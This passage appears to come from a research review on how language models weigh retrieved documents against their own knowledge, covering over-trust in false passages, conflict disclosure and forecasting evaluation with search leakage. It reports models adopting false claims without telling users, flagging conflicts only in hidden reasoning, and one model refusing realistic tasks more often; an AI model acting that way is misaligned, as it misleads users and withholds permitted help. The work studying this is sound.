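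One question is about the maximum daily dose of olanzapine for agitation in adults with psychiatric disorders. The reference answer is 30 mg, and GPT-4o's prior was 20 mg. The model accepted the document's figure when it was 30 or 45 mg, but answered 20 mg when the document gave 3, 12 or 300 mg. In general, models adopted an altered answer less often the further it was from the original.

The three models that provide token probabilities also followed the document less often when they were more confident in their prior answer. A 10-percentage-point increase in the probability of that answer was associated with a decrease of 1 to 4.5 points in how often the model followed the document, depending on the domain.

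The models chose as follows:

| Model | Only the prior was right: kept the prior | Only the prior was right: took the document's answer | Only the document was right: took the document's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus | 59% | 31% | 90% |
| Claude Sonnet | 44% | 40% | 88% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 39% | 49% | 86% |
| GPT-4o | 33% | 61% | 90% |
| GPT-3.5 | 24% | 63% | 84% |
| Llama 3 | 21% | 53% | 79% |

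(The paper also lists a "context bias" of 30% for GPT-4o and 16% for Claude Opus. These are half the rates above because they divide by both kinds of case together.)

GPT-4o and Claude Opus would score almost the same in a test with only true documents. The unaltered passages raised accuracy from 46.7% to 94.1% for GPT-4o and from 46.3% to 93.9% for Claude Opus, a skill of 0.89 for both. With altered passages, the skill calculated from the table is roughly −0.6 for GPT-4o and −0.4 for Claude Opus, assuming a false passage never leads to the right answer by accident.

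Wu and colleagues also tried a simple correction. They took the model's answers with and without the passage, ranked each answer's probability against those of other answers given under the same condition, and kept the answer with the higher rank. On the scale of the table, GPT-4o then gave up a right prior about 21% of the time, down from 61%, but kept a wrong prior over a right document about 17% of the time, up from 4%. Accuracy rose from 61.5% to 75.4% because the two kinds of case had equal weight. By these figures, the correction stops helping once the document is right in about three quarters of the cases where either the prior or the document is wrong but not both, as it may well be in an ordinary search.

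Adding four more documents on similar subjects also reduced how often GPT-4o adopted the false answer, from 58% to 38%, while its use of correct documents fell only from 90% to 87%. The extra documents hurt Claude Opus more than they helped. Its rate of adopting false answers fell from 29% to 24%, but its rate of adopting correct ones fell from 90% to 78%.

### Newer models

Newer models are not clearly more resistant. *MedMisBench* (Zhou, Zou and colleagues, 2026) tested models on medical questions, first alone and then with one false claim supporting a wrong option. GPT-5.4 changed 36% of its correct answers to wrong ones, Claude Sonnet 4.6 changed 40% and Gemini 3.1 Pro 65%. Gemini had the highest accuracy without the claims (83.5%, compared with 81.3% for GPT-5.4), so accuracy did not reliably predict resistance. These percentages aren't directly comparable with ClashEval's because the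 questions and false evidence were different and the percentages include changes to any wrong option, though most changes were to the option the claim supported.

Claims overturned correct answers far less often when they seemed to come from a patient. Averaged over 11 model configurations, the rate was 18.5% for these claims, 65.2% for plain statements, and 69.5% for claims written like a guideline or discharge note. More step-by-step reasoning made GPT-5.4 slightly more resistant and Gemini 3.1 Pro slightly less so. On a set of very hard questions, letting Gemini search the web and verify its sources lowered its rate from 81.5% to 16.1%. A warning that the added text might be false helped less, lowering the rate by 10 to 14 percentage points in three models.

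In another condition, the models saw a true claim for the right option and a false claim for every other option. Average accuracy fell only from 71.1% to 70.5%, but 18.7% of previously correct answers became wrong. The true claims corrected about as many answers as the false ones made wrong, so the over-trust is visible only after separating the results by whether the model's original answer was correct.

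### True documents about the wrong year

A document can also mislead without containing anything false. If a question asks for California's minimum wage on 1 January 2015, a sentence that gives the 2016 figure is true but doesn't answer it. Wang and colleagues paired each of these sentences with a false one that assigned the same wrong figure to the right year. On questions that the models had answered correctly without documents, the average results were:

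| Sentence supplied | Correct | Misled | Said the information was insufficient |
|---|---|---|---|
| True, but about something else | 57% | 29% | 12% |
| The same, with a stricter instruction | 7% | 15% | 78% |

The stricter instruction was to use only sentences that applied to the question and otherwise to abstain. It halved the misled rate, but mostly by making the models abstain on questions they could have answered. This followed the instruction but may not be what the user needs. Even when the input contained only the right sentence, the instruction lowered accuracy from 98.7% to 91.3%. Wang and colleagues therefore recommend reporting all three rates together, since an evaluator who reported only the misled rate would miss these losses.

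The false sentences misled the models 75% of the time when they appeared alone and 21% when the right sentence was there too. When both appeared, the models chose the false answer 38% of the time if the false sentence came first and 4% if it came second. The first sentence was also closer to the question, so either coming first or being near the question could explain the difference. True sentences about something else also misled the models when they appeared alone, but almost never did when the right sentence was added.

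### How the set-up changes the result

How often a model follows a false document depends heavily on the conversation around it. Jeripity Venkata (2026), in *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict*, asked five models 450 questions, mostly about creative works, such as who directed a certain film. He then added a sentence with a different answer, such as "The director of Supercock is David Nutter." (The real director was Gus Trikonis.) Three of the models followed the sentence at these rates:

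| Set-up | GPT-5.5 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| The sentence, then the question | 98% | 99% | 98% |
| The same, after a reminder of the model's earlier answer | 98% | 94% | 97% |
| The model's earlier answer as its own turn in the conversation, then "New source disagrees" and the sentence | 84% | 85% | 96% |
| Instruction to use only the document | 100% | 100% | 100% |
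| Instruction to use its own knowledge, with a warning that the document may contain errors | 6% | 8% | 12% |

The last two rows come from 100 of the questions. Depending on the row chosen, an evaluator could report that GPT-5.5 accepts any claim it is given or that almost nothing changes its answers. Jeripity Venkata argues that earlier studies contradicted each other partly because they used different set-ups without treating them as different situations.

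In the second set-up, GPT-5.5 followed the false sentence about equally often whether its prior was right (98.2%) or wrong (98.3%). The strength of the prior began to matter once the model's earlier answer was included in the conversation as its own turn. GPT-5.5 then followed the sentence on 95% of questions about the least-viewed Wikipedia subjects and 71% of questions about the most-viewed. Claude's rates were almost the same as GPT-5.5's, while Gemini followed the sentence about 95% of the time for both groups.

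The rates in the last row leave out replies that matched neither answer, so the low rates don't mean that the models otherwise kept their priors. The paper's breakdown by popularity implies about 18 such replies for GPT-5.5, 34 for Claude and 49 for Gemini. Gemini therefore gave its prior answer on only about 45 of the 100 questions. Some of these unmatched replies may be scoring errors, because the matching software ignored words of fewer than six letters and so could miss short surnames.

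The high rates in the first row probably overstate how readily the models accept false statements. An unsourced statement just before a question can look like a premise the user wants the model to accept. The last row shows that the models could often disregard the statement when told to. To predict how a product will behave, an evaluator should test it with the product's own prompt and the kind of documents it retrieves.

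None of these experiments measured how GPT-6 Astra or Claude Opus 5.5 respond to false documents. Wang and colleagues used both models, but only to prepare or check their questions.

### Rocks and glue in May 2024

The best-known case of over-trust is the advice about glue and rocks that appeared in Google's AI Overviews in May 2024. AI Overviews are summaries that a language model writes above some search results. Fortune (2024) reported that one summary recommended about an eighth of a cup of non-toxic glue, and that a reporter received another that read "eating the right rocks can be good for you".

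Google explained the errors in a blog post, *AI Overviews*. Before the screenshots spread, practically nobody had asked Google how many rocks to eat, and few web pages treated the question seriously. One of the only pages that addressed it was a satirical article that a geological software maker had republished on its website. Google added that many of the other screenshots were fake.

According to the post, AI Overviews show only information that top web results support, so the answer about rocks followed from the design. Most of the fixes Google lists change which pages the system uses or when it shows a summary. For example, Google limited satire and user-generated content and stopped showing summaries for some kinds of query. None of the fixes has the model compare a page with what it learned in training. The incident also doesn't show that the model had a correct prior to give up. Testing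 that would require asking it the same questions without the pages.

AI Overviews have since become more accurate, but they can still repeat their sources' mistakes. The start-up Oumi checked 4,326 searches for the New York Times and found 85% of the answers correct with Gemini 2 and 91% with Gemini 3, according to The Decoder's *Google's AI Overviews are correct nine out of ten times, study finds*. One answer gave the year Bob Marley's home became a museum as 1987 instead of 1986, and all three linked websites were flawed in some way, according to The Star's *How accurate are Google’s AI overviews?* (2026). Google objected that the test questions contained errors and didn't resemble real searches.

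### Telling the user about the conflict

Claude didn't repeat the claim from Germain's false page about hot dogs. The chatbots that did sometimes added that it might be a joke, he wrote in an article reprinted in the Namibian Sun. Accuracy and skill scores count an answer with such a warning the same as one without it. Germain told Scientific American that people who found the claim on his own website through a search engine might suspect him of bias. A chatbot's answer can hide whose website the claim came from, so the user depends more on the chatbot to mention a problem.

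Suppose a document gives the maximum dose of olanzapine as 45 mg, and the model's prior is the correct 30 mg. There are four possible outcomes:

| Answer | Conflict disclosed | Conflict not disclosed |
|---|---|---|
| 30 mg | The user learns that the document may be wrong | The dose is right, but the error stays in the document |
| 45 mg | The user has a reason to check | The user has no reason to check |

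The final answer identifies only the row. To identify the column, the evaluator has to score separately whether the reply mentions the conflict.

In *Choosing a Side Is Not Enough*, Luo, Rath and colleagues (2026) tested whether five models trust wrong documents. They took exam questions in health, psychology and economics, and kept those that every model answered correctly at least 80% of the time. A language model then wrote documents supporting a plausible wrong answer. In the first experiment, the models read a document, justified their choice in a few sentences and picked an option. The researchers also included questions from two older datasets, ConflictQA and FaithEval.

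The models gave the document's answer most of the time on every dataset except FaithEval, whose claims are easier to recognize as false. GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 5 kept their priors most often. Gemini 3.5 Flash behaved more like the two open-weight models, Qwen3.6-27B and DeepSeek V4 Pro. The models disclosed the conflict in only about a third of all replies, and GPT-5.4 did so most often. The psychology documents misled the models most, and the models flagged them least.

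Every model was much more likely to keep its prior when its reply mentioned the conflict. In most failures, the model adopted the false answer without mentioning any conflict. But Gemini and Qwen also sometimes pointed out the conflict and still chose the document's answer, which getting better at spotting errors would not fix.

Gemini, Qwen and DeepSeek mentioned the conflict considerably more often in their reasoning than in the justification they wrote for the user. Many chat products hide the reasoning, so their users wouldn't see the warning by default. Claude did the reverse, disclosing conflicts in its justifications that its reasoning hadn't mentioned. An evaluator therefore can't substitute the reasoning for the reply, or assume that a model missed a conflict because its reasoning doesn't mention it.

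Wang and colleagues found a similar gap between recognizing a problem and acting on it. They asked their models, in a separate request, whether each true but misplaced sentence applied to the question. The models correctly answered no 62% of the time. On those questions, the sentence still misled them in 20% of the cases where their priors had been right.

### Disclosure in realistic tasks

In their second experiment, Luo and colleagues replaced the exam format with ordinary requests. One document wrongly recommends draining the space around the lungs, instead of the sac around the heart, as the emergency procedure for a stab wound. In the low-stakes version, the user wants help expanding personal study notes. In the high-stakes version, the user is updating an emergency department's trauma protocol.

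GPT-5.4 usually did the task and had the highest rate of correcting the false claim. Claude Sonnet 5 refused more often and was less likely to mention the conflict when it complied. They were the only two models that complied less often when the stakes were high. Counting every refusal as a success would favour Claude, while counting every completed task as a failure would penalize GPT-5.4 for replies that included a correction. Luo and colleagues avoid both problems by scoring compliance and disclosure separately. They also record whether a refusal offers an alternative. For completed tasks, they record whether the reply corrects the claim, separates the document's content from the model's own knowledge, and gives the reader enough to check it.

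Disclosure fell from nearly 100% for the least plausible documents to about 25% for the most plausible, which users are also least likely to catch. The result is partly circular, because the same five models rated the plausibility and the top rating meant that the content was already true. In effect, models rarely flag errors they don't notice. This is still worrying, because all five had reliably answered the underlying questions without the documents.

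As with distrust of news reports, a disclosure rate for false documents means little without the rate for true ones. Models occasionally flagged a conflict in documents written to support the correct answer, perhaps because those generated documents contained other mistakes.

The scoring rules should also specify what counts as disclosure. Vague hedging doesn't tell the user which claim is in doubt, and Luo and colleagues require the reply to identify a conflict with the document's central claim. A separate disclaimer, such as a note that a claimed probability contradicts standard theory, would meet this standard. Zahraei and colleagues accepted disclaimers of this kind in summaries.

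## Scoring the use of evidence on questions about the future

A model can find a tenant's notice period in a lease, but a document available in July can only make a particular central bank decision in August more likely. Suppose a model gives a rate rise a probability of 0.30, then reads that two committee members voted for one at the last meeting. If such a vote is 3.5 times as likely before a rise as before a hold, the model should raise its probability to 0.60 and no higher.

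The table shows Brier scores for a model that ignores the report, one that moves the right distance and one that overreacts:

| Forecast after reading | If the rate rises | If it doesn't | Average over many such questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 0.490 | 0.090 | 0.330 |
| 0.60 | 0.160 | 0.360 | 0.240 |
| 0.95 | 0.003 | 0.903 | 0.363 |

The correct forecast, 0.60, never has the best score on a single question, because the model that overreacted scores best if the rate rises and the model that ignored the report scores best if it doesn't. The correct forecast scores best only when averaged over many questions. Its skill over the prior is then only 0.27, because the outcome was uncertain. The overreacting model has a skill of −0.10, although it moved its forecast in the right direction.

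### Fifty per cent, the model's prior or the market

An evaluator can compare forecasts with a constant 50%, with the model's own forecast without retrieval, or with an estimate from a market or a crowd. Tao, Li and Fan (2026) provide all three for the same questions in *ForecastGym*. In September 2026 they took 150 yes/no questions from Polymarket and Kalshi, where people trade contracts that pay out if an event happens, so the price is a rough estimate of the event's probability. Every two days they saved what four search services returned. Models later made forecasts from the saved results without seeing the prices.

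These are the Brier scores of four models on the 144 settled questions, and their skill relative to each reference. The scores use the last results saved before each event. The market's Brier score was 0.176.

| Model | Without evidence | With evidence | Skill against 50% | Skill over its own prior | Skill against the market |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 0.260 | 0.217 | 0.13 | 0.17 | −0.23 |
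| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.279 | 0.244 | 0.02 | 0.13 | −0.39 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.300 | 0.218 | 0.13 | 0.27 | −0.24 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 0.258 | 0.220 | 0.12 | 0.15 | −0.25 |

Gemini gained the most over its own prior, largely because that prior was poor. If it had answered 50% to every question after reading the documents, its skill over the prior would still have been 0.17. Some of the measured gain may therefore come from the model becoming less overconfident, so the score of a constant 50% forecast is worth reporting too.

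But a constant forecast of 50% can be very easy to beat. Wang, Wang and Deng (2026), in *Benchmarking Forecasting Agents on Yesterday's Tomorrows*, tested DeepSeek V4 Pro on 300 Polymarket questions, of which only 22% turned out to be "yes". With a news archive, its skill was about 0.42 against a constant 50%, 0.16 against a constant set to the share of "yes" answers, and 0.02 over its own prior. The second comparison shows how much of the 0.42 came from expecting most things not to happen, though nobody could have made that constant forecast because the share of "yes" answers isn't known in advance.

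The market price is a poor reference for measuring what documents contributed, because traders may know things that the documents leave out. It is the right reference for deciding whether a model's forecast is worth having when a price is already available. Markets also differ in quality. In a separate test by Wang and colleagues, 54 questions had a Polymarket price. Without retrieval, all eight models scored below Polymarket on those questions. With retrieval, six came close to it, and the best three scored slightly higher. Those agents chose their own searches, and many of the markets were thinly traded, which may explain why they did better than the models in ForecastGym. The difference may also be due to luck, since there were only 54 questions.

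### How a worse forecast can improve a better one

The best model in *When Do Language Models Add Value?* had a skill of −25% against an external forecast, yet combining the model's forecast with the external one gave a skill of about +3%. An invented example shows how both can be true. A market assigns every event a probability of 0.5. A model assigns 0.9 to half of the events and 0.1 to the rest. Of the events in the first group, 60% happen, compared with 40% in the second.

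The market's Brier score is 0.25 and the model's is 0.33, which gives the model a skill of −0.32. The model is right about which events are more likely but exaggerates the difference. Moving a quarter of the way from the market's forecasts to the model's gives 0.6 and 0.4, which are exactly right. These combined forecasts have a Brier score of 0.24, a skill of +0.04.

In general, let d be the model's forecast minus the external one, and e the external forecast minus the outcome (1 or 0). The best share of the distance to move is

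λ = −mean(d × e) / mean(d²)

It is positive when the model tends to disagree with the external forecast in the direction of the outcome, and 0 when the model's disagreements are unrelated to the forecast's errors.

The study estimated such weights separately for each source of external forecasts, using questions already settled, and then applied them to later questions. The 95% interval for the gain was 1.8% to 4.9%. The gain was clearer on smaller platforms than on Polymarket, where it was too small to distinguish from zero. The models' combined weight was 0.20 in the quarter of questions with the fewest traders or forecasters and 0.03 in the quarter with the most. A later test on 1,173 questions also showed a gain, but its interval included zero.

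The study tested gpt-oss and Llama models without retrieval, so the −25% reflects the quality of their priors and doesn't show that they used documents badly.

The models also made their forecasts without seeing the external estimate. When the researchers revealed it, the models' contribution to the combined forecast roughly halved, presumably because their forecasts became less independent. *Do Language Models Update their Forecasts with New Information?* (2025) gave three small models the human forecast as a starting point and found no measurable gain. Combining the forecasts afterwards therefore seems better. An evaluator should also keep market prices out of the retrieved documents, because otherwise a model that copies the price will appear to have used the evidence well.

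### What retrieval corrected and where it misled

In their main test, Wang and colleagues gave eight recent models 287 questions as of 1 July 2026, with and without retrieval. Retrieval improved every model's average score. The researchers then sorted the questions by whether the models' average Brier score was above 0.25, the score for always saying 50%:

| | Questions |
|---|---|
| Worse than 50% without retrieval, better with it (corrected) | 41 |
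| Better than 50% without retrieval, worse with it (misled) | 11 |
| Worse than 50% both times | 76 |
| Better than 50% both times | 159 |

On 28 of the 76, not one model beat the constant. Wang and colleagues read the research records for eight questions and describe four.

The corrected case was about the Bank of Korea. Without retrieval, the models extrapolated from a long run of unchanged rates and gave another hold in July a probability of 0.60 to 0.83. When given search results that reported a split vote, guidance from the governor and rising inflation, every model lowered its probability of a hold to 0.30 or less. The bank raised the rate.

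In the misled case, the question was whether India's space agency would launch an uncrewed test flight, Gaganyaan G1, by 15 September. With only the news archive, no model gave the launch a probability above 0.40. With web search instead, four models gave probabilities between 0.50 and 0.75. Two of them cited a launch window relayed on social media and gave it more weight than newer guidance from the head of the programme, who expected a launch at the end of 2026 or later. The launch didn't happen by that date. This case may not be typical, since seven of the 11 misled questions were about finance.

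Models still got the other two cases wrong with retrieval. They gave the live-action *Moana* a 0.72 to 0.99 chance of opening above $56.6 million, in line with industry forecasts. It opened at $43.1 million, below every published forecast, so there was no correct one to retrieve. On whether the US Mint would release a coin with Donald Trump's likeness by mid-September, the models found the long production schedule of a gold coin and applied it to every Trump coin. They missed a $1 coin that the Mint released on an unannounced fast track.

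The Gaganyaan and coin cases are real errors in weighing evidence, but the counts of 11 and 76 are not counts of errors. In the opening example, a forecaster who correctly moves from 0.30 to 0.60 ends up "corrected" on 60% of such questions and "misled" on 40%. A perfectly calibrated forecaster who is 74% confident on average will be on the wrong side of 50% on 26% of questions, roughly the same share as the 76. The balance between the two kinds of change is more informative, because a split as uneven as 41 to 11 would be very rare if the changes were only noise.

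### Sorting the evidence after the outcome is known

Tao and colleagues looked for the cause of bad forecasts in the evidence. They had Gemini 3.8 Flash read each saved set of search results together with the outcome, and label whether the results pointed towards that outcome, against it or both ways. Brier scores for the three groups were:

| Forecaster | Towards the outcome (310 sets) | Mixed (142) | Against the outcome (122) |
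|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 0.133 | 0.266 | 0.387 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.140 | 0.301 | 0.449 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.126 | 0.277 | 0.405 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 0.120 | 0.273 | 0.429 |
| Market | 0.137 | 0.222 | 0.313 |
| Always 50% | 0.250 | 0.250 | 0.250 |

A perfect forecaster would show the same pattern, so we can't conclude from it that the models handle good evidence as well as the market does but are too easily fooled by bad evidence. Suppose the evidence justifies a probability of 0.70. The event then happens 70% of the time, the label is "towards", and a forecast of 0.70 scores 0.09. The other 30% of the time, the same kind of evidence is labelled "against", and the same forecast scores 0.49. In the last column, a forecaster who reads no evidence gets the best score.

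The market's lead in that column is also hard to interpret, because its price reflects information outside the saved results and so should be less affected when those results point the wrong way. Knowing the outcome may also have influenced how the judge interpreted ambiguous evidence, and the judge was one of the models under test.

Tao and colleagues also examined the 111 cases in which the models trailed the market by more than 0.1. The judge attributed nearly three times as much of the gap to public information the models never received as to misreading. This comparison again relies on a judge who knew the outcome, but some misreadings are clear. One question asked whether more than 225 ships would pass through the Panama Canal in a week. Every model had read that the canal's limits allowed at most 226, yet three gave probabilities of 0.43 to 0.60, while the market price was 0.06.

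For a fairer split, a judge could rate the direction and strength of the evidence without seeing the outcome. The evaluator could then check how often events happened for each rating. If events happen 80% of the time when the evidence is rated as strongly supporting them, forecasts based on that evidence should average about 0.80.

### Testing whether a model moved the right distance

*Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?* (Igoe, Grand and colleagues, 2026) presents a test that can measure how much a model updates on evidence. Each question states a biological hypothesis, such as that a particular drug increases a gene's activity in one line of cancer cells. The model receives up to 16 results from related experiments and gives the probability that a held-out experiment supports the hypothesis. The questions cover drug effects, the genes that cancer cells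 need to grow, and links between genetic variants and traits. Half of the hypotheses are supported.

| Model | Brier score | Chance of ranking a supported hypothesis above an unsupported one |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 30B, without reasoning | 0.334 | 66% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.288 | 74% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.277 | 75% |
| Always 50% | 0.250 | 50% |
| Ibis0, without reasoning | 0.193 | 77% |
| Ibis0, classifier | 0.177 | 82% |

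The untuned models could tell likelier hypotheses from less likely ones, but they scored worse than the constant because their probabilities were generally too low. This may be partly because the test is balanced, while only about one in ten of the drug and gene measurements in the source data is positive. A low starting probability would be sensible outside the test. Telling the models to start from 0.5 modestly improved their calibration but made their rankings worse.

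The Ibis0 models are versions of Qwen3 that Igoe and colleagues trained on proper scoring rules. One writes out a probability and was trained with a reward of 1 minus its squared error. The other, a classifier, outputs a number directly and was trained on the log score. Both beat the constant in all three subjects.

A better final score doesn't show that training improved the use of evidence, because training can also improve the prior. On genetic variants, the classifier gave the correct answer an average probability of 0.73 before it saw any results, and 16 results added only 0.05. On the genes that cancer cells need, the average probability started near 0.5 and rose by 0.18.

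To test the updates themselves, Igoe and colleagues asked for a new probability after each result and calculated how much the odds had changed. Among cases with similar starting probabilities, they compared how often hypotheses were supported after large updates and after updates close to zero. If a model triples the odds for a group of hypotheses, their actual odds of being supported should be three times those of the group with near-zero updates. The comparison is summarized by a slope on a logarithmic scale, where 1 means that the updates are the right size on average and less than 1 means that they are too large.

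Untrained Qwen3 had a slope of 0.13, meaning that when it multiplied the odds by 10, the outcomes justified multiplying them by only about 1.35. On the log-odds scale, its probabilities moved further towards the correct answers than any other model's, but it had the worst Brier score. Ibis0 without reasoning had a slope of 0.89, the only one statistically compatible with 1. The classifier had the best Brier score, but its slope was 0.41.

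The 0.89 makes Ibis0 look somewhat better than it is, because the calculation leaves out updates of exactly zero, which were 68% of its updates. Random variation in the stated probabilities lowers the slope for every model that writes its probability as text, which makes those models look more prone to overreact than they are.

The training also carried over poorly to new subjects. Igoe and colleagues trained the classifier on each pair of subjects and tested it on the third. It scored 0.254 on drug effects, 0.234 on the genes cancer cells need and 0.299 on genetic variants, so it beat the constant in only one. It had learned to state more reasonable probabilities but not to rank hypotheses in a subject it hadn't been trained on.

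Comparing a model's updates with market movements is a rougher check that doesn't require outcomes. In ForecastGym, when Gemini kept notes between forecasts, its updates averaged 76% of the size of the market's and went in the same direction 59% of the time. Without any memory of its earlier forecasts, its updates were 24% larger than the market's and went in the same direction only half the time. *FutureSim* reports that GPT-5.5's forecasts on Nepal's next prime minister followed the market in the right direction, but with a delay. A market may be reacting to news that the model never received, so a smaller or later update isn't necessarily a mistake.

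### Search results that contain the answer

Waiting for events to happen is slow, so many evaluators use past events and restrict the search engine to pages dated before the question opened. These filters often fail. El Lahib, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval*, checked about 390 settled questions on two search engines, with a model judging the pages:

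| Share of questions with at least one page that | Google | DuckDuckGo |
|---|---|---|
| Contained major later information | 71% | 81% |
| Directly revealed the answer | 41% | 55% |

They describe four ways in which later information gets through:

- The publisher updates an old page. A missile database first published in 2017 listed launches up to 2023.
- An old article carries new links. A 2016 article had a sidebar about a North Korean missile launch in December 2023, which answered the question.
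- The page's date is wrong. One page gave 2020 as its last update but mentioned that Finland had joined NATO in 2023.
- A page leaves something out. A timeline of relations between the US and Iran up to 2025 mentioned no war, which suggested that none had begun by 2024.

To measure the effect, El Lahib and colleagues had gpt-oss-120b forecast 93 questions from 2025, after its knowledge cutoff. Its Brier score was 0.244 without retrieval, 0.242 with clean pages and 0.108 with pages that contained major leaks. The skill over the prior was 0.01 with clean pages and 0.56 with leaky ones. All 93 questions had at least one page that revealed the answer, so the average inflation across an ordinary test would be smaller. Leaks through search raise the apparent gain because they improve only the run with documents, whereas memorized test questions improve the prior and leave documents less to add.

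Tao and colleagues found the same problem when they repeated their searches after the outcomes of 60 questions were known. The search service Exa returned results that came close to stating the outcome for 92% of the questions, even with its date filter on. Gemini's Brier score was 0.080 with those results and 0.224 with results that another service, Tavily, had returned before the events.

An evaluator who plans ahead can prevent leaks of later information by saving search results while the questions are still open. For past questions, Wang and colleagues used an archive of news pages captured before the forecast date, along with web pages that a model had screened for later information. The screening model was given neither the question nor the answer, so it couldn't remove a page just because the page's prediction had come true. In the runs that used web search alone, it withheld 16% of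 the pages it reviewed. The archive alone produced about four fifths of the gain from both sources, so most of that gain can't be due to leaks.
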